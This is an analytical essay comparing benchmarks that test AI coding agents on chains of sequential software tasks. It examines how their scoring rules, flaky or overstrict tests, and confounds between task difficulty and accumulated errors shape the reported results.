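In the `slugify` chain, the agent resolves `double_space` at step 1 and leaves `triple_space` unresolved. At step 2 it resolves `max_length` and `exact_cut`, but `double_space` and `edge_spaces` regress. At step 3 it resolves `whole_words`. The totals are four resolved, one unresolved and two regressed. The resolving score is therefore 4 ÷ 5 = 80%, precision is 4 ÷ 6 = 67% and F1 is 8 ÷ 11 = 73%.

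The missed `triple_space` fix lowers the agent's score only at step 1. The test counts as unrecovered at step 2, and all three repaired tests count as recovered at step 3, but neither status affects the formulas. An agent that had left the three faults in place would get the same scores, as long as it passed `whole_words`. SWE-Chain avoids penalizing the same failure more than once, but in doing so it gives no credit for repairs.

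The formulas also count tests rather than mistakes, so if the agent renames one function that 50 tests call, that counts as 50 regressions. Precision doesn't measure the share of old behaviour that survived, because its formula leaves out preserved tests. Two agents that each break ten tests get different precision scores if one resolves more new tests.

Lam and colleagues ran nine combinations of eight models and three coding tools in April and May 2026. For the averages below, each combination had one chance per upgrade to repair crashes that the tests revealed.

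| | Resolving | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine combinations | 44.8% | 65.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (best) | 60.8% | 80.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57.5% | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-HS in OpenCode (lowest) | 20.2% | 34.2% | 21.2% |

On average, the agents delivered less than half of the new behaviour. A precision of 65.4% means about one broken test for every two new tests that pass. Chains varied in difficulty, with average resolving rates from 23.3% to 68.5%. Each combination attempted each chain only once because a single chain could cost about $150 with the strongest models. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance. Stronger models have since appeared.

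Lam and colleagues also report Final Passing, a measure of the codebase's health at the end of the chain. It averages 86.6%, much higher than 44.8%, but an agent can fail most of the upgrades and still finish with a test suite that mostly passes, because most of a mature package's tests cover behaviour that existed before the chain began.

### Behaviour that no test covers

Cascading tests only protect behaviour that a test checks. Without the `triple_space` test, a benchmark would have recorded a complete fix after step 1 of the `slugify` chain, and the repository would have started step 2 with the same fault but no inherited test failure.

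Pan and colleagues describe a real case from a Python library that reads schedules for automatic jobs. The first task was to make it work under Python 3, which had dropped some names from Python 2, including the function `xrange`. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced the old names only in the function the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that step and the next. By the third task, commits from the project's history had added code that relied on the developers' definitions. Those names didn't exist in the agent's version, so eight of the ten tests failed in code unrelated to the request.

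The accumulated tests had all passed, so they did not reveal the problem. Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent treated the symptoms and missed the wider requirement. That seems a fair judgement of the fix's quality, since a definition for the whole file is clearly more robust. But the code that crashed was written for the developers' version of the file, and an agent that had updated every use of the old names at step 1 could have had the same problem.

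### Unstable tests

Some tests pass or fail at random, for example because they depend on timing or a network connection. Such a test can look like a regression at one step and a fix at the next, even though the agent changed nothing relevant. Longer chains make this problem worse because the evaluator keeps rerunning the same tests. A test that fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs, which would be enough to fail the whole chain if the scoring rule allows no regressions.

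To avoid this, Pan and colleagues discard any task whose tests give inconsistent results in repeated runs. Lam and colleagues accept a release if fewer than 0.25% of its tests fail on the developers' own code. By their definitions, a test that fails on that code isn't upgrade-related, but it can still count as regressed if it passed on the agent's previous version. These failures are probably too few to affect the averages much.

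### Tests that demand unstated details

A harder problem is a test that requires something no task description mentioned. In a case from ChainSWE, the developers fixed a bug in MONAI, a medical imaging library, with a patch to five files. The issue named only two of them, so the agent edited those two and left out the supporting changes in the other three. At a later step the agent made the correct edit, but a test failed because it depended on one of the missing changes. Jin and colleagues class this as an agent error called undershoot. An experienced developer might have noticed that the other files needed work. Still, the agent had done what the issue described, and the later issue gave it no reason to revisit the earlier fix.

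Replaying the developers' patches can't detect this kind of unfairness, because those patches contain the unstated details and so pass the tests. When a replay shows that a failure comes from the agent's code, the agent may have made a mistake, or it may have made a reasonable choice that differs from the developers'.

Names are a common source of such failures. Pan and colleagues found that 26% of the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain involved missing names or attributes, or functions called with arguments they didn't accept. Another 38% involved only wrong results. In 28% the agent had produced no valid change, and the rest couldn't be classified. The naming failures occurred even though two language models and two human reviewers had checked that the instructions covered the tests. Some may be the agent's mistakes, since it can get a name wrong even when the instruction states it. But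 137 of the 300 instructions are based on short commit titles and, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, may leave things out.

If all accumulated tests must pass, an unfair test at step 1 fails every agent at every later step, whereas SWE-Chain's scoring counts it only once. Vague requirements can still have a large effect under SWE-Chain's scoring. Lam and colleagues gave agents five versions of the requirements for one chain of upgrades to pytest, a tool for running Python tests. Given only a statement of each problem, Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 62.6% of the upgrade-related tests, but its precision was 7.8%, or about 12 broken tests for every new one that passed. When the requirements also described the expected behaviour and what had to stay the same, it resolved only slightly more tests, 66.1%, but its precision rose to 88.1%. GPT-5.5's precision rose similarly, from 9.5% to 92.1%.

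The agents delivered nearly as much new behaviour with the shorter text, so most of the extra regressions probably occurred because the agents didn't know which existing behaviour to preserve or how far the change should go. Since precision is calculated by counting tests, a few incompatible choices in code that many tests use could explain much of the difference. The experiment covers one chain with one run per version, but an 80-point change in both models is too large to explain by chance alone. A benchmark's regression rate can depend heavily on its task descriptions as well as on its agents.

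SWE-STEPS reduces the problem by giving agents the function names, but designers have other options. Lam and colleagues supply a placeholder when a test file imports a name the agent's code lacks, so the missing name doesn't stop every test in the file from running. Zeng and colleagues derive both the requirements and the grading from a single source for the 69 tasks in Multi-step SWE, which have 5 to 15 steps each.

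Orlanski and colleagues go furthest by testing the finished program only through typed commands or web requests, so the agent can name and arrange its functions as it likes. They also ignore differences in formatting and order that don't matter. This works because the problems are new programs whose external interfaces are fully specified. Tests from a real project's history usually call its internal functions directly, so benchmarks built from pull requests can't easily do the same.

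## How step scores combine into chain scores

Once an evaluator has decided which tests count, each step of a chain either passes or fails. Benchmarks differ in how they combine these results into a single chain score. Suppose an agent attempts the same five-step chain twice, and a step passes only if all accumulated tests pass.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
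| Attempt A | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attempt B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In attempt A, the agent makes a mistake at step 3 that also fails step 4, then repairs it at step 5. In attempt B, it makes its only mistake at the last step. Five common measures give different pictures of these attempts:

- The step success rate is the share of steps that pass. It is 60% for A and 80% for B.
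- Completion at the final state only requires the code to pass every test after the last step. A completes the chain and B doesn't.
- Completion with every step correct requires a pass at each step. Neither attempt achieves this.
- The on-track share at a given step is the share of attempts that have passed that step and all earlier ones. It is 100% at steps 1 and 2, 50% at steps 3 and 4, and 0% at step 5.
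- Success in at least one of several attempts gives credit for the chain if any attempt completes it. Here the agent succeeds if only the final state counts, but not if every step must be correct.

Attempt B has the higher step success rate, but only attempt A ends with code that passes everything. Scores based on several attempts also need careful reading, because hidden tests make it possible to pick out the successful attempt in a benchmark, which a user usually can't do.

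All five measures score each step as pass or fail. Deng and colleagues also report recall, the share of required changes the agent implemented, which gives credit for a partly finished milestone.

### Stopping at the first failure

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ends a chain as soon as a step fails. Engineers wrote its 26 tasks, which have 5 to 15 steps each and 227 in total. Some steps deliberately overturn earlier requirements. The agent keeps its code and conversation from one step to the next. After each step, the evaluator runs every test that currently applies, and the agent receives the next instruction only if they all pass.

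Let r_k be 1 if step k passes, and 0 if it fails or the chain ended before it. The score for one attempt at a chain of N steps is

S = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) ÷ N

S is the fraction of the chain that the agent finished before its first failure, because later steps earn no credit. Attempt A would score 40% and attempt B 80%. The evaluator would stop attempt A after step 3, so the repair at step 5 would never happen.

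The benchmark's main score, MT@4, is based on four attempts at each task. A step counts as passed if at least one attempt reached and passed it. The score averages these results over the steps in each task, then over the tasks, so it measures how far the best of the four attempts got. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at 54.0%, and finished 42.3% of the tasks in at least one attempt.

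Shen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that continuing after a failure would mix the ability to keep working code intact with the ability to repair broken code. They acknowledge that the rule may underrate agents that can recover. BOBA-Bench never stops a chain early, so its results show roughly how often agents recover. In the first attempts of its ten models, Cuadron and Gupta count 1,697 chains that broke at some request, and 360 of them (21%) passed every test by the end.

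Under this rule, the score also depends heavily on where a mistake occurs. In a ten-step chain, an agent that fails at step 2 scores 10%, while one that makes the same mistake at step 9 scores 80%.

### Giving more weight to later states

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores the code after every round and gives later rounds more weight. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python repository and targets a version that is 71 commits newer on average. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another, normally running the same model, changes the code to meet them. Because the requirements come from the current failing tests rather than a fixed list, unfinished work can come back in the next round.

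The evaluator counts the tests that the code passes after each round. If the starting version passes b tests, the target version passes t and the current code passes n, the "normalized change" a is

- a = (n − b) ÷ (t − b) if n is at least b
- a = (n − b) ÷ b if n is less than b

So a is 1 when the agent has closed the whole gap, 0 when it has made no net progress and −1 when it has broken every test that passed at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average of these values over N rounds:

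EvoScore = (γ¹a_1 + γ²a_2 + … + γᴺa_N) ÷ (γ¹ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

All rounds count equally when γ = 1, and later rounds count more as γ increases. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 over three rounds, and another scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. With γ = 1, the first agent leads by 0.57 to 0.43. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the second agent leads by 0.59 to 0.54. As γ grows without limit, only the final round matters.

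The choice of γ also changed the rankings in practice. Among the 20 models that Chen and colleagues tested, those from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings as γ increased, and those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose. The researchers interpret EvoScore as a measure of maintainability, because an agent should do better in later rounds if its earlier code is easy to change. But an agent can also do well in later rounds because it works slowly and steadily, or because it is good at the harder requirements left until the end.

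The normalized change can also hide broken tests. If b is 80 and t is 100, an agent that fixes 12 tests and breaks 2 gets the same 0.5 as one that fixes 10 and breaks none. It helps that Chen and colleagues separately report how often an agent got through a whole task without breaking a passing test. Most models did this in less than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

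### Why long chains fail even without carried-over harm

Chain completion rates are usually much lower than step success rates. Multiplying the success rates of the steps can produce a large gap even if the agent's earlier work isn't getting in its way.

If steps succeed independently, the chance that an agent gets every step right is the product of its chances on the individual steps. For 20 steps at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The agent therefore fails nearly two-thirds of its attempts at the chain, even though nothing it did earlier makes later steps harder.

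The average step success rate doesn't determine the completion rate either. In each case below, the average is 95% and earlier steps don't affect later ones.

| How success varies in 20-step chains | Average step success | Every step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has a 95% chance | 95% | 36% |
| Steps have a 100% chance in half the chains and 90% in the other half | 95% | 56% |
| Every step passes in 95% of chains and fails in the other 5% | 95% | 95% |
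| Every chain has one impossible step and 19 certain ones | 95% | 0% |

In the second row, the easy half of the chains always succeeds and the harder half succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), for an average of 56%. Completion is higher than in the first row because the failures are concentrated in fewer chains. In the last row, by contrast, every chain has one impossible step, so none is completed.

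In EvoCode-Bench, Shen and colleagues also measured each step separately, starting the agent from a reference solution to all the earlier steps. Averaged over the models, this single-step success rate stayed between 52% and 57% from step 3 to step 8, but the share of tasks credited by MT@4 fell from 46.7% at step 1 to 21.3% at step 5. They conclude that the state of the agent's own code causes much of the decline.

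But the two measures differ, because an agent gets credit for step 5 under MT@4 only if it passes five steps in a row. If an agent had a 55% chance of passing each step and its earlier code did no harm, one attempt would pass all five steps 5% of the time, and at least one of four attempts would do so 19% of the time. That is close to the observed 21.3%. The calculation is rough, since it assumes the same chance of success for all models and tasks, but it shows that a fall of this size can occur even if earlier code does no harm.

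### BOBA-Bench: 95%, 74% and 51%

BOBA-Bench is the largest test of this kind so far. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models on all 280 of its 20-request chains, with eight attempts each. Each request starts a new conversation on the code left by the previous one. The agent can't see the tests and isn't told whether it passed or that the request belongs to a chain. The chain continues through all 20 requests whatever happens.

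On average, 51% of chains were complete at the final state and 39% had every step correct, but the results differed greatly between models. The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Complete at the final state | Every step correct | Complete in at least one of eight attempts | Requests completed within chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (best) | 66.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
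| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 82.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 63.9% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (lowest) | 39.2% | 27.5% | 60.0% | 66.2% |

The paper's abstract contrasts the 51% with a 95% success rate for requests "taken one at a time". It also reports that the models completed 66% to 84% of the requests within chains, or 74% on average. The difference between 95% and 74% does not isolate the effect of working in a chain, because the two rates cover different requests and define success differently.

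The 95% appears to come from an experiment in which the models attempted the fifth, tenth or fifteenth request of a chain on the developers' code, with all earlier requests working. Individual models succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. But the experiment only includes points in a chain that the model had also reached with its own code, retrying each earlier request until it passed, so the 95% probably leaves out many of the hardest parts of the chains.

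The rate within chains covers every request the evaluator graded. A request counts as completed only if the tests inherited from earlier requests also pass, so a mistake causes every later request to fail until the agent fixes it. These repeated failures account for most of the uncompleted requests. In the models' first attempts, 18.3% of requests failed only because of an inherited failure. Another 8.6% had a new failure, so on about 91% of requests the agents made no new mistake that the tests detected.

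The share of chains with every step correct is also close to what multiplication predicts. If each of twenty independent requests had a 95% chance of success, all twenty would succeed 36% of the time, and the models averaged 39%. Cuadron and Gupta did a similar calculation for each model, using the rate at which chains with no earlier failures failed at the next step. Assuming this rate is constant along the chain, they predicted each model's score to within three percentage points.

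This measure can't show whether broken code makes later requests harder, because a chain has already failed by the time the agent starts building on a mistake. Broken code can affect completion at the final state, which depends on what the agent does after a failure, but that score doesn't separate how often the agent makes mistakes from how often it repairs them. Cuadron and Gupta base their argument that mistakes harm later work on separate experiments, which vary the number of earlier failures, who wrote the code and the feedback the agent receives.

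### Some chains are much harder than others

Chains differ greatly in how likely models are to complete them. If every chain had a 51% chance of completion on each attempt, at least one of eight attempts would succeed for 99.7% of chains. On average, the models completed only 71% of chains at least once in eight attempts, because repeated attempts at the same chain mostly have the same outcome.

The gain from repeated attempts depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra completes slightly more chains per attempt than GLM-5.3-Flash, but counting the best of eight attempts raises its score by only 11 points, compared with 26 for GLM-5.3-Flash. A ranking on that basis would put GLM-5.3-Flash well ahead.

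Different models also tend to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 of the 280 chains, and no model completed another 44. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of chains in each group would be less than one. When two models failed the same chain, they first failed at the same pull request 45% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

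Some of these shared failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 re-examined 1,733 failures that another model had attributed to the benchmark or could not explain. It labeled 795 of them, about 17% of all new failures, as cases where a hidden test was stricter than the request or contradicted it. No human checked these labels, so the share is approximate. A request with such a test is like the impossible step in the table above.

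### Multi-step SWE and the step after a failure

Multi-step SWE has much larger steps. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, and the agent has two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes a Lua interpreter and then updates it for four later versions of the language in turn. Zeng and colleagues gave nine models four attempts at each task. They scored every step, even after a failure, and counted a task as solved only if every step passed.

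Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of steps but solving only 18.5% of tasks. It solved 31.9% of tasks at least once in four attempts. Across all nine models, the on-track share fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last fifth, while the share of steps passed fell less, from 40.7% to 27.8%.

Here the completion rate, 18.5%, is much higher than multiplying the step scores would suggest. If each step passed independently 56.8% of the time, an agent would complete 6% of the shortest tasks, which have five steps, and 1% of tasks of the median length, eight steps. The successes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks or attempts.

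Results for consecutive steps show the same concentration. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. This looks like strong evidence that a failure damages later work.

As in FeatureArc, though, part of the contrast probably comes from differences in difficulty, and these could even produce all of it. Suppose that for 40% of the pairings of a model with a task, every step has a 75% chance of success, and for the other 60%, every step has a 5% chance. Earlier steps have no effect on later ones. A passed step is then a sign that the model is probably working on a task that suits it, so the next step will probably pass too. The calculation goes as follows:

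- Overall step success is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 33%.
- Two steps in a row pass with probability 0.4 × 0.75² + 0.6 × 0.05² = 22.65%.
- After a pass, the next step passes 22.65 ÷ 33 = 69% of the time.
- After a failure, the next step passes (33 − 22.65) ÷ 67 = 15% of the time.

These figures are almost the same as the observed 70.2% and 14.1%, and the overall rate of 33% is close to the nine models' average of 35%. The split is invented, but the actual results also vary widely. The models' step success rates range from 13.9% to 56.8%, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

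Zeng and colleagues' step-by-step results for one task also suggest that difficulty affects pass rates. The agent builds a program that processes Ethereum transactions and updates it through 14 versions of the network's rules. Of 36 attempts, 13 to 16 passed each of the first seven steps, 10 to 12 passed each of the next four, and 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, which add new kinds of transactions and cryptographic operations. Only three attempts passed the thirteenth step but six passed the fourteenth, so at least three passed the fourteenth after failing the thirteenth.

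Still, earlier failures could plausibly cause later ones. Many of the tasks start with an empty workspace, so an agent that never built a working database index will struggle when a later step relies on it. Most of the graders also retest earlier behaviour, so an unrepaired fault can fail the next step even if the new work is good. The optimization tasks could help separate this effect from difficulty. In 88% of their failed steps, the agent's code gave correct output but wasn't fast enough, which should rarely break anything later. If a failed step predicted another failure just as strongly in these tasks as in the others, difficulty would be the more likely reason.

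Multi-step SWE has no isolated baseline, which would give results for the same steps starting from reference code. Zeng and colleagues list this baseline as future work, to separate accumulated errors from the difficulty of the steps.

### The same step from two starting states

To find out whether carried-over work does harm, a researcher needs to give the same model the same step twice, once on the developers' code and once on the code that the agent left. The effect on that step is

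success rate from the developers' code − success rate from the agent's code

Suppose the step is to limit addresses to 20 characters in the `slugify` library. Say the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts when it starts from the developers' code, and in 70% when it starts from code that contains its own incomplete fix for extra spaces. The request is the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain the 20-point difference.

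This comparison also requires the same instruction, harness and conversation in both cases. Only the current step's tests should count, so that inherited failures don't lower the success rate on the agent's code. Each starting state needs several attempts, since one success and one failure could easily be due to chance.

Even then, the two starting states differ in more than one way, because humans wrote the developers' code and it doesn't contain the agent's mistakes. Separating the effects of these differences requires a third starting state, with code that the agent wrote and that passes all the earlier tests.

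## The same pull requests in isolation, in sequence and as one specification

For SWE-STEPS, Shastry and colleagues at Fujitsu Research gave coding agents the same pull requests separately, in sequence, and together in one document. These three settings differ in more than the starting code, so the results are hard to trace to one cause.

The paper appeared in April 2026. Its main claim is that isolated evaluation overstates agents' success by up to 20 percentage points. Shastry and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, shortens the benchmark's name to SWE-STEP but gives the same figure and dataset size.

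### Three settings

The full dataset has 963 pull requests in 168 chains, but Shastry and colleagues tested agents on only two subsets. They ran five models on Mini, which has 80 pull requests in 15 chains, and only the two cheapest models on Lite, which has 276 pull requests in 50 chains. The main experiments used OpenHands, an open-source harness that gives the model a terminal, a file editor and a task list.

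The paper calls the three settings Individual, Global and PRD, short for product requirements document.

| | Individual | Global | PRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | The developers' code before each pull request | The agent's code from the previous pull request | The developers' code before the first pull request |
| Conversation | New for each pull request | Shared along the chain | One for the whole chain |
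| Requirements | One pull request | One pull request at a time | All pull requests at once |
| Tests the evaluator runs | This pull request's | This pull request's and all earlier ones' | Those of all pull requests |
| Test cycles | 3 per pull request | 3 per pull request | 3 times the number of pull requests, pooled |

The agents are not allowed to run tests. They work in cycles of up to 40 iterations, and the evaluator runs the tests after each cycle. If any fail, the agent receives the error output and tries again, with up to three cycles per pull request. SWE-bench, by contrast, gives no feedback from its hidden tests. In the PRD setting, a second agent writes a plan before the coding starts.

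Suppose an agent's first fix to the `slugify` library handles two spaces but not three, and the second request is to add a length limit. In the Individual setting, the agent adds the limit to the developers' code and gets feedback only about the limit. In the Global setting, it adds the limit to its own code, and the feedback may include an error about three spaces. In the PRD setting, it receives both requests at the start and can design the function for both.

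### Results on the Mini subset

As in SWE-bench, a pull request succeeds only if both groups of tests pass. All five models did worse in the Global setting than in isolation.

| Model | Individual | Global | PRD | Drop from Individual to Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.25% | 43.75% | 45.00% | 22.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.25% | 48.75% | 37.50% | 7.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.75% | 43.75% | 38.75% | 10 points |
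| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.25% | 31.25% | 27.50% | 20 points |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.75% | 32.50% | 37.50% | 11.25 points |
| All five together | 54.25% | 40.00% | 37.25% | 14.25 points |

The ranking also changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by 10 points in isolation, but GPT-5.2 Chat leads by only four pull requests out of 80 in the Global setting.

The agents also cost more to run when they worked on a whole chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged $14.27 per chain in the Individual setting, $21.46 in the Global setting and $47.08 in the PRD setting. The other four models' costs rose in the same order, so lower spending doesn't explain the lower success rates.

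These models all date from 2025. Zeng and colleagues tested much newer ones in November 2026 but didn't include an isolated baseline, so their results don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

### Where the 20 points come from

"Up to 20 percentage points" describes the models with the largest drops, and slightly understates those drops. The average drop on Mini is about 14 points. Shastry and colleagues also write that performance falls by 15% to 25% across all models, but this doesn't match their table, where GPT-5.2 Chat lost 7.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 10.

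With only 80 pull requests and one result per model and setting, chance could explain some of these differences. If the pull requests were independent, the 95% margin of error on each drop would be about 15 points, and only the drops for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are larger than that. This margin is rough because using the same pull requests in both settings makes the comparison more precise, while shared code and conversation within a chain make it less precise. Still, all five models' scores dropped.

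One repository accounts for most of the loss on Mini, which is a bigger problem. The table adds up the successful pull requests across all models tested on each subset.

| Repository | Mini: Individual | Mini: Global | Lite: Individual | Lite: Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conan | 39 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| DVC | 12 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 18 of 48 | 15 of 48 |
| Haystack | 31 of 35 | 29 of 35 | 66 of 90 | 38 of 90 |
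| Moto | 44 of 75 | 35 of 75 | 73 of 156 | 49 of 156 |
| Pandas | 41 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 50 of 110 | 33 of 110 |
| Sqlglot | 50 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 36 of 98 | 13 of 98 |
| Total | 217 of 400 | 160 of 400 | 276 of 552 | 172 of 552 |

On Mini, the models together lost 57 successes, 34 of them (60%) in Sqlglot, a library that translates between dialects of the database language SQL. Sqlglot supplies only two of the 15 chains, but they are long and contain a quarter of the pull requests. Without Sqlglot, the average drop shrinks from about 14 points to 8. On the 60 pull requests from the other five repositories, Gemini 3 Pro passed 32 in both settings and GPT-5.2 Chat passed 34 in both.

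Mini alone is therefore weak evidence for a general gap of 20 points. The Lite results are better evidence, because the loss there is spread over all six repositories and Sqlglot accounts for only 22% of it. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 56.5% to 36.6% and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini from 43.5% to 25.7%. Leaving out Sqlglot only reduces the average drop from 19 points to 18. A gap of nearly 20 points looks real for these two models, but it is less clear for stronger models, which Shastry and colleagues ran only on Mini.

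The number of complete chains, meaning those in which every pull request succeeds, hardly changed between the Individual and Global settings. On Mini, the five models completed 8 of 75 attempted chains in the Individual setting and 9 in the Global setting. On Lite, the two models completed 6 of 100 in the Individual setting and 5 in the Global setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed both Conan chains in the Global setting and neither in the Individual setting. However, so few chains were complete in either setting that the count could not have fallen much.

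### Long chains and large test suites

Shastry and colleagues also report that agents do worse on longer chains and on chains with more tests. In the PRD setting, GPT-5.2 Chat's success rate falls from over 60% on the chains with the fewest tests to about 10% on those with the most.

But on Mini, these comparisons are hard to separate from differences between repositories. Its chains have 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 11 pull requests. Sqlglot has 20 pull requests in two chains, so one must have 9 and the other 11. By the same arithmetic, Moto has one chain of 9 or 11, and the other four repositories have none. Results for the longest chains therefore come mostly from Sqlglot. Sqlglot and Moto also have by far the most tests per chain, so the comparison by number of tests is largely between these two repositories and the other four.

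The models passed half of Sqlglot's pull requests in isolation, so these pull requests are not unusually hard on their own, and the length of the chain itself plausibly hurts performance. One could test this directly by splitting the same Sqlglot history into shorter chains and checking whether agents pass more of the later pull requests.

### New behaviour and existing behaviour

The averages in the table below are calculated from the paper's figures for each repository, because some of its printed averages are wrong. For GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, for example, the Global row repeats the Individual averages of 87.16% and 56.15%, but the repository figures average 83.5% and 42.2%.

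| Mini, all five models | Individual | Global | PRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass tests passed | 59% | 51% | 42% |
| Pass-to-pass tests passed | 85% | 87% | 85% |

The agents implemented less of the new behaviour in the Global and PRD settings than in isolation, but broke no more of the existing tests. On Lite, Gemini Flash passed 52% of the fail-to-pass tests in isolation, 33% in the Global setting and 28% in the PRD setting. (The table of test results labels the last two rows Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably a misprint for Gemini 3 Flash.) Shastry and colleagues suggest that agents working with a lot of earlier material struggle to find the right place to edit, so they tend to leave the code unchanged.

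Averages over tests can mislead, though, because a few pull requests have many more tests than the rest. In isolation, GPT-5.2 Chat failed one of the seven Haystack pull requests but 37 of the repository's 64 fail-to-pass tests. That one pull request must have at least 37 of the 187 fail-to-pass tests in Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60 fewer fail-to-pass tests in the PRD setting than in the Individual setting, and 47 of those were in Haystack, where it solved only three fewer pull requests.

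Other pull requests seem to have no fail-to-pass tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini passed six Moto pull requests in isolation but only three of that repository's fail-to-pass tests. Unless several pull requests share a test, an agent that changed nothing would have passed at least three of those six. Such pull requests raise the success rates in all three settings and could hide part of the difference between them.

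The stable pass-to-pass rate doesn't rule out widespread regressions either. Shastry and colleagues take these tests only from the test files that each pull request modified, about 35 tests per pull request on Mini, so damage elsewhere in the repository can go unnoticed.

### Whether earlier tests count toward the score

Cascading tests could lower the Global scores in two ways. If a pull request succeeds only when all accumulated tests pass, part of the gap comes from counting the same mistake against several pull requests. If the earlier tests appear only in the feedback, a mistake lowers later scores only when it interferes with the agent's later work.

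The paper doesn't say which reading is correct, but its definitions and figures fit the second better. Shastry and colleagues define success by the pull request's own tests. The totals on Mini, 187 fail-to-pass and 2,812 pass-to-pass tests, are also the same in every setting. They would have grown if the evaluator had counted earlier tests again at each later step. The Global percentages for each repository are consistent with these totals. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro's 11.11% on Sqlglot is 2 of 18 fail-to-pass tests.

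This isn't conclusive, since the evaluator could require all accumulated tests to pass when it judges a pull request and still count each test once in the percentages. But if the second reading is right, the gap reflects worse work on the current pull requests rather than counting old failures again.

Earlier tests can still do harm through the feedback. An agent may try to repair an old failure before it finishes the current request, or use its remaining cycles on that failure afterwards. Superseded tests would make this worse, because the Global feedback could include errors that the agent can fix only by undoing the current request. In the PRD setting, where all the tests run on the final code, even a perfect solution would fail superseded tests. Some may remain, since Shastry and colleagues describe checking each pull request's tests against the developers' code before and after that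 pull request, but not replaying whole chains or withdrawing any tests.

### Three changes at once

The Individual and Global settings differ in the code, the conversation and the tests in the feedback. Shastry and colleagues attribute the gap to "spillover" from earlier buggy or inefficient code. Spillover may explain part of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much, because a long conversation could distract an agent even if its earlier code were perfect. The PRD setting doesn't help separate the causes, because it also changes how the requirements arrive, adds a planner and pools the test cycles.

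Results with a second harness, Aider, suggest that the conversation affects performance. Shastry and colleagues ran two models on Lite with this open-source programming assistant, which lacks OpenHands' method for shortening a long conversation.

| Model with Aider, on Lite | Individual | Global | PRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 30.8% | 10.1% | 12.7% |

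Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped by 33 points in the Global setting, far more than the headline figure. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, which was in both experiments, kept about a third of its isolated successes with Aider and about three-fifths with OpenHands, so the size of the gap depends partly on the harness. Aider's fail-to-pass results improved when Shastry and colleagues cleared the conversation after each pull request, which also points to the conversation as one cause.

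### SWE-Milestone: from over 80% to 38%

Deng and colleagues report a much larger gap. In the isolated version of SWE-Milestone, the agent starts each milestone from reference code. In the continuous version, it works through a repository's milestones by building on its own code, in a conversation that the harness shortens when necessary. It submits each milestone once and doesn't see results from the hidden tests, though it may write and run its own tests.

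For each milestone, Deng and colleagues calculate

- Recall = fixed ÷ required
- Precision = (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1)
- Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here "required" is the number of fail-to-pass tests, "fixed" is how many of them the agent's code passes, and "broken" is the number of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The paper averages the scores within each repository and then across the seven repositories. It also reports the share of milestones that are resolved, meaning every test passes.

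They tested 12 models in 15 combinations with four harnesses. The table shows six combinations in the continuous version.

| Model and harness | Score | Precision | Recall | Milestones resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands (highest score) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 29.6% | 29.6% | 47.6% | 5.9% |
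| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI (most resolved) | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex CLI (lowest score) | 13.5% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 4.8% |

The leading models score over 80% in isolation. Scores drop most in scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes from 93.2% to 21.1%. In Element Web, Gemini 3 Flash in isolation outscores every model in the continuous version, including the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5.

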